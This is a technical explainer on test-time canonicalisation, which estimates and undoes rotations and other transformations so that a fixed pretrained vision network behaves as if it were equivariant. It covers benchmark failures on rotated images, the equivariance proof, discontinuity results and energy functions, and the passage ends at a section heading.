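# Test-time canonicalisation: undoing input transformations so that a pretrained network behaves as if it were equivariant

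## Why pretrained networks fail on transformed inputs, and four remedies

Test-time canonicalisation is a method for getting correct outputs from a trained neural network when its inputs are rotated, scaled, sheared or otherwise transformed. At test time, meaning when the trained network is in use, a procedure estimates the unknown transformation and undoes it. The network then runs, unchanged, on an input in the same pose as its training data. If the output also has a pose, as an outline around an object does, a last step transforms the output to match the original input.

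The problem appears even on very easy data. ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, correctly labels 99.35% of clean test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) applied unknown affine transformations (combinations of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting) to the digits, and the same network's accuracy fell to 55.48%. Perspective distortions lowered it only to 87.95%. Most of the affine-transformed digits were still readable in principle, since a network designed for such transformations labels about 95% of them correctly.

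### Upright training data

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs are right on the training images. It doesn't directly constrain the output for any other image. The training images are also a skewed sample, because people mostly photograph things the right way up and in good light. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this habit "photographer's bias". They attribute some failures of two widely used models to it: CLIP, which matches images with text, misclassifies objects photographed from uncommon viewpoints, and SAM, which outlines objects, draws wrong outlines around sideways objects.

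An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. An upright photograph of a bus is in-distribution for nearly any vision model. The same photograph upside down is much less so, although it contains the same information.

The failure starts early, in the image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that all later processing depends on. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) fed pairs of characters, one upright and one rotated, to the encoders of CLIP and several other models. The two sets of features stayed close for rotations up to about 30 degrees and diverged at larger angles.

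### How current models handle rotation

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, still have this weakness despite training on far more images than a digit classifier. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked several of them whether a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. GPT-5 was right on every upright image, 81% of upside-down ones, 41% of those turned by 90 degrees and 59% of those turned by 270 degrees. People scored 97% or more at every angle. Niu and colleagues suggest that the models met mostly upright images in training, so "upright" became their default answer. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found a similar split when it tested nine open models on rotated objects. The models detected that an object had rotated 84.2% of the time, but correctly judged whether the turn passed a 90-degree threshold only 37.1% of the time, barely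 above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

A model that is bad at identifying rotations might still recognise the objects in a rotated image, however. Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Relations Break* by turning images by 90 degrees and asking how the objects in them relate to each other. On one set of yes/no questions, MMRel, GPT-5.1 fell from 89.83% to 58.82% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90.87% to 53.25%. On another, R-Bench, GPT-5.1 hardly changed (80.15% to 78.51%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27 points. The larger drops should be read with caution, because rotation may change the right answer to a question such as whether the cup is above the plate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.45% on the rotated MMRel images, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which hints that its errors were systematic.

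Reading text is a cleaner test, because rotating a receipt doesn't change what is written on it. In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) rotated scanned receipts by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, in equal numbers, and measured how many fields each system extracted correctly. They then used a small classifier to estimate each receipt's orientation, turned the receipt upright based on that estimate, and ran the same systems again.

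| System | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) | Rotated, then corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | 64.5 | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Tesseract | 49.1 | 24.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.3 | 47.8 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 46.6 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.1 |

docTR and Tesseract are conventional text readers; the others are general models. About a quarter of the "rotated" receipts were in fact upright, and docTR's 15.6% is close to a quarter of its upright score, which is roughly what one would expect if it read the upright receipts as usual and almost nothing else. The last column matters most here. Nothing changed between the second and third measurements except the pose of the input, so the pose accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a useful exception: it had next to nothing to gain.

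How badly a model does on transformed images depends a good deal on what they show. Qiu and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 two images and asked whether rotating one could give the other. It recognised 99% of the matching pairs for photographs, 85% for sketches and 53% for printed letters. The gap is approximate, because the letters were rotated by different angles from the photographs and the models tended to answer "no". Still, it fits the idea that a detailed photograph offers other clues, such as fur, wheels or sky, when the overall shape has become unfamiliar.

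The named GPT, Gemini and Claude models all have stronger successors, and the exact figures will become outdated. Some newer open models show the weakness too. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) reports how often two of them identified all of a puzzle board's rules. On boards overlaid with cell coordinates, rotation lowered this rate by 33.4 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 397B and 16.2 for Gemma 4 31B. On plain boards, low contrast and low resolution changed it by no more than 6.2 points.

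Telling a model about the rotation does not seem to help much. Shin and colleagues added the angle to GPT-5.1's prompt, but this barely improved its accuracy. Using an automatic orientation detector to turn the images upright first brought its accuracy to 95.04% on one group of multiple-choice questions, against 95.36% on the original images. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B had to predict what a printed string would read after a half-turn. It was right 2.05% of the time, and never when the prompt also gave the rule for finding the answer.

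### The vocabulary of transformations

A transformation is an operation that turns one input into another, such as rotating a photograph of a mug 90 degrees clockwise. If x is the original photograph and g is the rotation, then g·x is the rotated photograph. The inverse of g, written g⁻¹, undoes it. Here, g⁻¹ rotates g·x 90 degrees anticlockwise, which gives back x.

A transformation group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo without leaving the set. The four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees form the group C4. A quarter-turn followed by a half-turn is a three-quarter turn, which is also in the set, and so is the inverse of each rotation. C4 also includes the rotation by 0 degrees, which leaves the image unchanged. The eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees form the group C8, and rotations by any angle form a continuous group. Cropping does not belong to such a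 group because no operation on the cropped photograph can restore the missing edges.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Under C4, the photograph of the mug has an orbit of four images. A plain printed H has an orbit of two, because a half-turn leaves it unchanged. The canonical form is the one member of the orbit chosen to represent all the others. For the mug, the natural choice is the upright view.

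Two further terms describe what a model f does when its input moves along an orbit. Schmidt and Stober (2024), in *Tilt your Head*, give the standard definitions:

- f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in the group. The rotated mug gets the same label as the upright one.
- f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g in the group. The output turns with the input.

Classification needs invariance because its output, a label such as "mug", has no orientation. Segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, needs equivariance because its output is a mask laid over the image. If the photograph turned by 90 degrees and the mask did not, the mask would cover part of the table and miss part of the mug.

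Invariance is only desirable when the transformation doesn't change the right answer. On the tumbling-E chart, which opticians use for patients who cannot read Roman letters, the letter E appears in four orientations and the patient says which way each one points. Rotating every E to its usual position would erase the answer. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave such charts to consumer chatbots. All of them read right-facing Es with 88% to 100% accuracy, but on a chart of upward-facing Es, in their default fast modes, GPT scored 96.6% and both Claude and Gemini scored zero. When wrong, Gemini mostly answered "right", the letter's usual direction, while Claude mostly answered "down", which a simple preference for the usual pose does not explain.

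### Four remedies

Data augmentation changes the network's weights by training on transformed copies of the data, so that rotated mugs become in-distribution. It is simple and works with any architecture, but the number of copies multiplies with each kind of variation, so eight rotations, five sizes and five degrees of shear make 200 versions of every picture. The resulting invariance is approximate, and Singhal and colleagues cite earlier findings that augmentation struggles with rare classes and lowers accuracy on some classes. In *TIR-Bench*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on between 1,000 and 15,000 rotated images of text, and its accuracy on rotated text showed no upward trend with the amount of data.

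An equivariant architecture has layers that guarantee equivariance to a chosen group, whatever values the weights take. This requires training a different network, so the property can't simply be added to an existing one. Each new group also requires new design work, as Schmidt and Stober note. The approach suits transformations with a simple mathematical description, such as rotations in the plane. It does not extend to a change of camera position around a solid object, where the new view contains surfaces that were hidden in the old one.

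Test-time augmentation leaves the network's weights unchanged. It runs the network on several transformed copies of the input and averages the predictions. If the copies cover every member of a finite group, the averaged classifier is exactly invariant, because transforming the input by a member of the group only reorders the terms of the sum. For segmentation, each mask must be returned to the original pose before averaging. The method requires one run of the network per copy, and most of the copies may be out-of-distribution, which brings bad predictions into the average. In Niu and colleagues' experiments with a voting scheme, combining predictions helped one model but had mixed results for another. They rotated each image four ways, asked the model for the angle each time, subtracted the rotation they had added, and took the majority answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on images turned by 270 degrees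 rose from 21% to 86%, with little change on upright ones. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a weaker model, went from 95% on upright images and 3% on upside-down ones to between 52% and 56% at every angle.

Canonicalisation also leaves the network's weights unchanged, and it normally runs the network only once for the final prediction. A canonicaliser, which may be a search procedure or a small trained network, estimates the transformation g that produced the input and applies g⁻¹ to recover the canonical form, which the main network then processes. A predicted label needs no further change, but a predicted mask must be transformed by g to line up with the input. The method depends on an accurate estimate, and the large models in the rotation tests would be poor canonicalisers if simply asked for the angle. In Goswami and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o identified which of twelve rotations had been applied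 to an English document 34% of the time, while their dedicated classifier, with about 304 million parameters, did so 98% of the time.

Developers of test-time methods often compare them to human vision. In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the time people take to decide whether two drawings show the same object increases steadily with the angle between them, as if people were mentally rotating one of the objects. Singhal and colleagues model their method on this mental rotation. Schmidt and Stober also compare test-time methods to the way people tilt their head or step closer when a view puzzles them. These comparisons explain where the idea came from, but whether a given canonicaliser works has to be measured.

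In some recent systems, the model itself uses image tools to undo the transformation. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on 60 rotated images of text. It scored 8.3% when it could only look at the image, and 53.3% when it could also run code to manipulate it, for instance by rotating it. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to do this by rewarding it first for restoring the right orientation and only then for correct answers. Its score on documents with random rotations and flips rose from 50.2 to 77.3, compared with 62.6 for a version rewarded only for answers. The trained model canonicalises its input at test time, but training changed the weights of the network that answers the question, so the method can't be used when a pretrained network must stay unchanged.

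## Why undoing the transformation makes a fixed model equivariant, and where the guarantee stops

A fixed network can be part of an equivariant system because the transformation can be handled entirely outside the network. *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* (Kaba, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) gave a general construction for this, and much of the later work on test-time canonicalisation builds on it.

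### The construction and its proof

The construction starts from a trained network f, a transformation group and an energy E. An energy is a function that gives each input a number, which should be low when the input looks like the training data. For an input x, the canonicaliser goes through the transformations g in the group, undoes each one and computes the energy of the result. It keeps the transformation with the lowest energy:

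g* = the g that minimises E(g⁻¹·x)

The canonical form is g*⁻¹·x. The network processes this, and a last step applies g* to the output:

F(x) = g*·f(g*⁻¹·x)

For a label, F(x) is just f(g*⁻¹·x).

The complete system F is equivariant: F(k·x) = k·F(x) for every k in the group. To see why, replace x with k·x and go through the steps again:

1. The canonicaliser now looks for the g that minimises E(g⁻¹·k·x).
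2. Write u for k⁻¹g. Since g⁻¹k is the inverse of u, the quantity to minimise is E(u⁻¹·x). This is the original problem with u in place of g, and u runs through the whole group as g does, so the minimum is at u = g*. That means g = kg*.
3. The new canonical form is (kg*)⁻¹·k·x = g*⁻¹·k⁻¹·k·x = g*⁻¹·x, the same as before.
4. The output is kg*·f(g*⁻¹·x), which is k·F(x).

The proof assumes that a single transformation has the lowest energy. It assumes nothing else about f or E, so neither has to be equivariant. The method can therefore be used with an ordinary pretrained network.

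A trained canonicaliser that outputs g* directly has to be equivariant itself, so the construction partly moves the problem from the network to the canonicaliser. Kaba and colleagues point out, however, that the canonicaliser can be a much simpler network than f. Energy minimisation avoids the requirement because it searches the whole orbit, which is the same set of images whichever member the search starts from.

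Step 2 depends on the transformations forming a group. Suppose the canonicaliser only tries rotations between -30 and 30 degrees. It can reach the upright view from an upright photograph but not from one turned by 50 degrees, so the two inputs get different canonical forms. The group also has to contain the transformation applied to the input, because a search over rotations won't undo a shear.

Kaba and colleagues prove that if the network f is already equivariant to some of the transformations, the canonicaliser can leave those to f. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so its internal features shift when the image shifts. To make this network equivariant to both rotations and shifts, the canonicaliser only needs to find the rotation.

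### A worked example with four rotations

This example uses the group C4, the photograph of a mug with its handle on the right, and made-up energies: 2 for the upright photograph, 7 when it is turned 90 degrees clockwise, 9 when it is upside down and 6 when it is turned 270 degrees clockwise. The table gives the energy that the canonicaliser computes after undoing each of the four rotations.

| Input turned by | Undo 0° | Undo 90° | Undo 180° | Undo 270° | g* |
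|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 0° |
| 90° | 7 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 90° |
| 180° | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 180° |
| 270° | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 270° |

Every row holds the same four numbers in a different order. The lowest, 2, always belongs to the upright mug, so all four inputs have the same canonical form.

For segmentation, suppose the input is the photograph turned 90 degrees clockwise, so that the mug's handle points down. The canonicaliser turns the photograph upright, and the network draws a mask with the handle on the right. The last step turns the mask 90 degrees clockwise, so that its handle points down and it lies over the mug in the input.

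### When the consistent answer is wrong

If the energy of the upside-down mug were 1 instead of 9, the upside-down view would have the lowest energy in every row, so the canonicaliser would convert all four inputs to that view, including the upright one. The system would still be exactly equivariant, but the network would always receive an upside-down mug, and if it mislabelled that view, all four answers would be wrong.

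Singhal and colleagues therefore separate invariance from accuracy. For accuracy they add three assumptions:

- At least one member of the orbit is in-distribution. This fails if the photograph is so foggy that the network would misread it at any angle.
- The energy is lower for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones. An energy that happened to be low for plain, smooth images would break this assumption once the group included scaling, because shrinking the mug to a speck leaves a mostly plain image.
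- The network performs best on in-distribution images.

Under the first two assumptions, the minimiser is an in-distribution image, and under the third, the network is likely to do well on it. Any view can serve as the canonical form, upright or not, if it is the same for the whole orbit and in-distribution for the network.

"In-distribution" has to refer to the training data of the network that makes the prediction, which is easy to overlook when the energy comes from a different model. If a hospital stores its scans sideways and trains a classifier on them, an energy based on internet photographs might rotate each scan to an angle absent from the classifier's training data.

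Even when all three assumptions hold, the answer can be wrong. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a typical 9. Both views are in-distribution, and a good network will confidently classify whichever one it gets. No energy can fix this, because a 6 and a 9 share nearly the same orbit and an invariant classifier must give the whole orbit one label. The remedy is to choose a smaller set of transformations. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) use an out-of-distribution (OOD) score as their energy, which measures how unlike the training data an input is. They call a low score necessary but not sufficient for the right pose, especially for classes whose pose is ambiguous. Kaba and colleagues raise a related problem with some astronomical and biological images, which may contain nothing that marks one orientation as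 natural.

An experiment by Kaba and colleagues roughly shows how much the choice of canonical form matters. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, a plain convolutional classifier had an error of 4.90%. Adding a C4 canonicaliser with frozen random weights lowered this to 3.91%, and training the canonicaliser lowered it to 2.41%. Both canonicalisers were equivariant to C4, so the difference between them must come from which poses they chose. The classifier was trained on the canonicaliser's output, so it could adapt to odd poses. A bad choice of pose would probably raise the error of a fixed network more, because a fixed network cannot adapt.

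### Symmetric inputs and ties

The proof assumed a single best transformation, which symmetric inputs such as a printed H don't have. Undoing a rotation of 180 degrees gives the same image of the H as undoing a rotation of 0 degrees, so if one gives the lowest energy, both do. An input's stabiliser is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. Under C4, the H's stabiliser contains the rotations by 0 and 180 degrees, while the mug's contains only the rotation by 0 degrees.

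The estimated transformation cannot be strictly equivariant on a symmetric input. Suppose an image H looks the same after a half-turn r, and h(x) is the rotation estimated for an image x. Equivariance would require h(r·H) = r·h(H). Since r·H is the same image as H, h(H) would have to equal r·h(H), but no rotation equals itself plus a half-turn.

Kaba and colleagues replace this requirement with a weaker one, relaxed equivariance. It allows F(g·x) = g′·F(x), where g′ may differ from g as long as both have the same effect on the input, g′·x = g·x. They prove that the canonicalised model has this property whenever tied transformations differ only by an element of the stabiliser, as the two for the H do.

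For labels, relaxed invariance and ordinary invariance are the same, so these ties are harmless. For masks, they differ slightly. Suppose the network misses the bottom left foot of the H. Depending on how the program breaks the tie, the final mask lacks either the bottom left foot or the top right one. A strictly equivariant model could not make this mistake, because its output for a symmetric input must also be symmetric. Kaba and colleagues regard the extra freedom as an advantage. In a symmetric molecule, for instance, one may want to predict different charges for two atoms in matching positions, which a strictly equivariant model cannot do.

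Ties between different images, however, can break invariance. In the mug example, suppose the 270-degree view has an energy of 2, the same as the upright view, and the program tries the rotations in order and keeps the first minimum it finds. The inputs turned by 0, 90 and 180 degrees all end up upright. The input turned by 270 degrees already has an energy of 2 when the program undoes 0 degrees, so it stays on its side. The four inputs therefore no longer share a canonical form, even though every search found a true minimum.

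Exact ties like these should be rare. Kaba and colleagues conjecture that, under weak assumptions, neural networks can provide energies that almost never have them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary OOD score doesn't guarantee this, and they test the resulting canonical forms experimentally. For point clouds, which describe a shape as a set of points, *LexiCan* (2026) uses a rule that settles every tie, so that each cloud has a single canonical form even if it is symmetric.

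### Why some canonicalisers must jump

Near-ties are harder to dismiss. If the upright and sideways views have energies of 2.00 and 2.01, a little camera noise can reverse their order. The canonical form then jumps by a quarter-turn although the input has hardly changed, and the network's output may jump with it.

A better energy would widen the gap for this mug. But Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that, for several common groups, every canonicaliser is discontinuous, meaning that at some inputs an arbitrarily small change can make the canonical form jump.

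One of their theorems covers finite groups, and the mug illustrates the idea behind it. In a gradual fade from the upright photograph to the same photograph turned by 90 degrees, no blend looks the same after a half-turn, provided the mug photograph itself doesn't. Exactly one of the four rotations therefore takes each blend to its canonical form. If the canonical form never jumped, this rotation could not change during the fade, because the group contains no rotations between quarter-turns. The canonicaliser would then apply the same rotation to the first and last images, so their canonical forms would differ by 90 degrees, as the images do. But a canonicaliser has to give both images the same canonical form, so there must be a jump somewhere in the fade.

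The jump may well happen at a double exposure that no camera would produce. The theorem doesn't determine how close the jumps are to realistic inputs or how many inputs they affect.

The standard example for continuous rotations is a cloud of points in the plane. A natural rule is to rotate the cloud about the origin until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the first point is at (0.001, 0) and the second is at (1, 0), the cloud needs no rotation. If the first point moves to (-0.001, 0), the rule rotates the cloud by a half-turn, which sends the second point to (-1, 0). Moving the first point by 0.002 has therefore moved the second point of the canonical form by 2. The rule is undefined when the first point is exactly at the origin. Using the second point to fix the angle causes the same problem for clouds whose second point is near the origin.

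Dym and colleagues show that, for rotations in d dimensions with d at least 2, there is no continuous canonicalisation of clouds with d or more points, so a cleverer rule would not help. The impossibility starts at two points in the plane and three in space. If the group also includes reflections, it starts at d + 1 points. In the proof for the plane, pairs of points scaled to a fixed total size form a three-dimensional sphere, and their orbits form a two-dimensional one. A continuous canonicaliser would have to place the second sphere inside the first in a way that their topology forbids.

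Some other transformations are easy to undo continuously. Subtracting the first point from all the others undoes any shift of the cloud, and sorting a list of plain numbers undoes any reordering. But sorting points in the plane by their horizontal coordinate is not continuous, because a tiny sideways movement can make two points that are far apart vertically swap places in the list.

The same researchers looked for a jump in working software. They trained a published canonicalisation program for point clouds on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects in 40 categories, and fed it clouds close to a degenerate one whose points all lay in the same direction. For pairs of these nearby clouds, the canonicaliser's outputs differed on average by 111% of their own size. Near an ordinary asymmetric cloud, the difference was 0.0017%. The final predictions differed by 4.1% near the degenerate cloud and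 0.09% near the ordinary one. So trained systems do have these jumps, though here the main network removed most of the effect. The researchers chose the degenerate cloud on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary inputs land near one.

*When and How to Canonize* (2026) gives bounds on how well canonicalised and invariant models generalise from training data. The bounds for the two kinds of model differ by at most a factor equal to the number of transformations in the group, which is four for C4. The paper concludes that for small groups the two kinds of model should not differ very substantially.

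### Ways around the jump

A jump in the canonical form doesn't have to cause a jump in the output. In *Regularity in Canonicalized Models*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka give an example where the inputs are numbers, the group consists of shifts by whole numbers, and the canonical form is the part after the decimal point. As the input rises past 1, the canonical form climbs towards 1 and then drops to 0. If the network f gives the same output for 0 and 1, the complete model is continuous there. They prove that, in general, the complete model is continuous exactly when f gives the same output for all the canonical forms that meet at each jump.

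A jump between two poses does no harm if the network gives the same answer for both. But making a network meet this condition everywhere is difficult. In the cases that Tahmasebi and Jegelka examined, doing so often required imposing exponentially many constraints or solving another invariance problem of the same kind. And if the network is fixed, we cannot impose constraints on it.

Dym and colleagues propose averaging over several candidate transformations, with weights that depend on the input. Averaging over a selected set of transformations, called a frame, was already an established technique. With equal weights, continuity requires very large frames. The frame must include all n! orders for reordering n points, and infinitely many angles for rotations in the plane.

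Unequal weights solve this problem. For a cloud in the plane, each point defines the rotation that would bring it onto the positive horizontal axis. The weight of that rotation depends on the point's distance from the centre and falls smoothly to zero as the point approaches the centre. The first point in the earlier example therefore loses its influence before its rotation starts to change rapidly. The final prediction is the weighted average of the network's outputs, and it changes continuously.

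Weighted frames also help with symmetric inputs. An ordinary frame must contain at least as many transformations as the input's stabiliser, which *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024) describes as a remaining obstacle for highly symmetric objects. Dym and colleagues remove this requirement by treating transformations that differ only by an element of the stabiliser as equivalent. This is enough for labels, but outputs that have a pose need further conditions on the network or the frame.

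The price is more runs of the network. In the plane the frame needs up to n runs for n points, and in space up to n(n - 1), which is nearly a million for a cloud of 1,000 points. In practice one would average over a random sample. Dym and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits turned into clouds of 100 points in random order, with a separately trained classifier for each method:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
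|---|---|
| No canonicalisation | 25.5 |
| Sorting by horizontal coordinate | 85.6 |
| Weighted frames, 1 sample per test digit | 74.2–75.5 |
| Weighted frames, 25 samples per test digit | 88.4–88.7 |

The two figures in each range come from two kinds of weighted frame. The simple, discontinuous kind provides most of the gain over no canonicalisation. Removing the discontinuities adds about three percentage points but requires 25 times as many runs of the classifier.

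*Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) proves that an average over just the minimisers of an energy is continuous only if the set of minimisers changes continuously with the input. When two poses tie exactly, the set has two members, and the slightest change to the input removes one. To keep the average continuous, the poses' weights must change gradually, so poses with nearly the lowest energy must also get some weight. Sampling from a distribution over transformations can achieve this.

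*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) removes the jump without averaging by letting the pose depend on the network and the class. To score an image for the class "horse", the method turns the image to the angle that gives the network's highest horse score, and records that score. It does the same for every other class, then picks the class with the highest recorded score.

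The highest horse score across rotations changes continuously with the image. Suppose two images are similar enough that their horse scores differ by less than 0.01 whenever both are rotated by the same angle. Then their highest scores also differ by less than 0.01. The best angle may jump, but only when the old and new angles have the same score, so the highest score doesn't jump. The highest score is also invariant to rotation, because rotating the input changes only the order in which the search tries the same images.

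On randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects, this method reached 81.1% accuracy with one point-cloud network and 91.6% with another. Kaba and colleagues' canonicalisers reached 79.7% and 90.0% with the same networks. These gains of about 1.5 points are modest given reported error margins of up to 1.3 points.

Lin and Levie note that their approach also applies to pretrained networks, but in their experiments the networks were trained on inputs posed in this way. This probably matters because the method also gives every wrong class its most favourable pose, and a network trained only on upright images hasn't learned to give misleading views low scores. An upside-down 6, for example, would get a high score as a 9. With a fixed network, adaptive canonicalisation therefore guarantees continuity and invariance, but it still needs something like the assumptions of Singhal and colleagues to be accurate.

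### Approximate search and the pixel grid

All these guarantees assume that the search finds the true minimum. For C4, it can do so with four energy evaluations. A continuous group has infinitely many members, so a search can only approximate the minimum, and the invariance becomes approximate too.

A small error in the estimated rotation usually does little damage. If the canonicaliser tries 36 rotations, 10 degrees apart, one of them is always within 5 degrees of the best angle. Two versions of the mug may then reach the network a few degrees apart, which most classifiers tolerate. The error doesn't misalign a mask, because the last step reapplies the same rotation that the first step undid. The network may still make mistakes because its input is slightly tilted.

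Large errors come from local minima, which are poses with a lower energy than their neighbours but not the lowest overall. An upside-down mug might be one if tilting it slightly either way makes it look even stranger. A search that starts nearby can stop there, while a search from another version of the same photograph finds the upright view. Lindner and colleagues warn that the canonical form can then be out-of-distribution, which can harm inputs that were fine before the search.

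Finally, the proof assumes that undoing a rotation restores the original image exactly, since step 3 cancels k⁻¹ against k. This is true when an image is a function on an infinite plane, which is how Kaba and colleagues describe it, but they note that in practice a program has to approximate the operations by interpolation. On a square grid of pixels, a quarter-turn only moves pixels to new positions, so C4 is exact, but C8 is not because it includes 45-degree turns, which require interpolation.

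Rotating a square photograph by 45 degrees pushes its corners, about 17% of the picture, out of the frame. Rotating it back leaves those corners blank, so the rotation has no exact inverse. The remaining pixels also fall between the old grid positions, so the program has to compute each new value from several neighbours. This blurs fine detail, and the reverse rotation blurs it again. Scaling can also lose information. A photograph shrunk to half its width and height keeps a quarter of its pixels, and enlarging it cannot recover the rest.

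A program can limit the damage by computing every candidate directly from the original input, instead of rotating one candidate to get the next. It can also add a border before rotating so that the corners aren't cut off, although the network may not have been trained on images with such borders. Neither measure makes the inverse exact, so the canonical form of a tilted photograph is still slightly blurrier than that of an upright one and has a slightly different energy. If the energy is very sensitive to blur or blank corners, its minimum can move to an angle that avoids them, even if the mug isn't upright at that angle.

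## Choosing an energy that recognises the usual pose

An energy can make a system almost perfectly invariant and still put every input in a pose absent from the network's training data. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) rotated point clouds of ModelNet40 objects onto their principal axes, the directions in which the points spread out most. For every network tested, accuracy on rotated clouds then stayed within 2 percentage points of accuracy on unrotated ones. But the principal axes depend only on the cloud's own shape, not on how objects usually stand in the dataset, so the canonicalised clouds were out-of-distribution for the trained classification layers. A fair test had to compare them with reference clouds rotated in the same way.

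A fixed network needs an energy that is lowest at the pose it was trained on. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* gives E(x) = -log p(x) as the natural ideal, where p is the probability density of the training data. The minimum over an orbit is then the version of the input most likely to have occurred in training. Nobody knows p for photographs, so practical methods use substitutes for this energy.

The substitute only has to rank the poses of the same object correctly. As Kim and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to the energy of every member of an orbit changes nothing, so the energies of a mug and a bus don't have to be comparable.

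### The classifier's own logits

A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The standard logit energy uses that total:

E(x) = -log Σ exp f_y(x)

Here f_y(x) is the logit for class y, and the sum runs over all classes. The energy requires no training data, no second model and no access to the inner layers.

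Suppose a classifier with the classes "mug", "bowl" and "hat" gives the upright mug the logits (6, 1, 0) and the sideways mug (3, 2.5, 2).

- Upright: e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰ = 403.4 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 407.1, so E = -6.01.
- Sideways: e³ + e²·⁵ + e² = 20.1 + 12.2 + 7.4 = 39.7, so E = -3.68.

The upright view has the lower energy, as it should. Its prediction is also more decisive, with a probability of 99% for "mug" against 51%.

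These two properties don't always go together. Adding 4 to each of the sideways logits gives (7, 6.5, 6). This leaves the probabilities unchanged, with "mug" at 51%, but lowers the energy to -7.68, below that of the upright view. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. Trained networks tend to produce larger logits for typical images, but this is an empirical observation and has exceptions.

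The highest probability is an alternative that ignores the overall level, but Schmidt and Stober cite earlier findings that it is often far too high for out-of-distribution inputs. Any energy of this type can also be wrong for the same reason as the prediction. If a rotated 5 activates the features of a 9, that activation produces both the wrong label and the low energy.

### False confidence along the orbit

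Schmidt and Stober measured how logit energy changes as images move along their orbits. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, confidence rose again when the items had turned by 90 degrees. They attribute this to how the clothes line up in the training images, because turning an item by 90 degrees strongly activates the network's detectors for horizontal edges. Confidence also rose when they enlarged an item until it was a few coarse pixels, or shrank it until it disappeared. The same bumps appeared in a second common measure, the entropy (spread) of predictions averaged over several runs with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

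Their remedy has three steps:

1. Run the network several times with dropout and average the energies, which removes some of the noise.
2. Smooth the averaged energy along the orbit, so that each value is a weighted average of its neighbours. This flattens isolated dips.
3. Replace the energy with its curvature, which is large at the bottom of a sharp dip and near zero on a plateau.

On a grid of equally spaced transformations, the curvature of the energy E at position i is proportional to E(i-1) + E(i+1) - 2E(i), and the search picks the position where it is highest. Suppose the energies around the correct size are -4, -6 and -4. The expression equals -4 - 4 + 12 = 4 at the correct size. At the smallest size in the search, where the object is a speck, the energy is -7 and the only neighbouring energy is -6.5. The method fills in the missing neighbour by repeating the speck's own energy,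 so the expression equals -6.5 - 7 + 14 = 0.5. The search therefore picks the correct size, even though the speck has lower energy.

This works well at the ends of the search range. A false dip in the middle, such as the one at 90 degrees, is harder to remove, because curvature helps only if the false dip is less sharp than the true one. Overall, the combined measure identified the canonical form at least as well as the two simpler measures.

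Dropout gives most of its benefit within a few runs. On FashionMNIST images with affine transformations, going from 1 dropout run to 10 raised accuracy by 9.46 percentage points, and going from 10 to 50 added only 1.38. However, the network must contain dropout layers, and many don't, so Lindner and colleagues left the technique out of their comparison.

The remedy doesn't help when a transformation can bring a different object into focus. SI-Score is a set of test images made by pasting objects from ImageNet, a large photo collection, onto unrelated backgrounds. When Schmidt and Stober let their method shift and enlarge the images in the part of SI-Score that varies the object's location, the accuracy of a vision transformer, ViT-B16, fell from 33.3% to 29.7%. In one image, a slice of pizza on a lakeside background, the search selected a view of the lakeside. The lakeside is a typical ImageNet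 view, so the low energy was in a sense correct, but the image was labelled as pizza.

False confidence at extreme sizes is also a problem in principle. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* gives the example of scaling points in the plane by any positive factor, with the squared distance from the origin as the energy. Shrinking a point always lowers its energy, so there is no minimum and the search never ends. A usable energy must rise again for extreme transformations. Lindner and colleagues tested this on MNIST by searching beyond the range of transformations they had applied to the digits. With 480 evaluations per image, an energy based on stored training features performed only slightly worse than in the restricted search. Logit energy still performed much worse, which suggests that it does not rise reliably at the extremes.

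### Distance to stored training features

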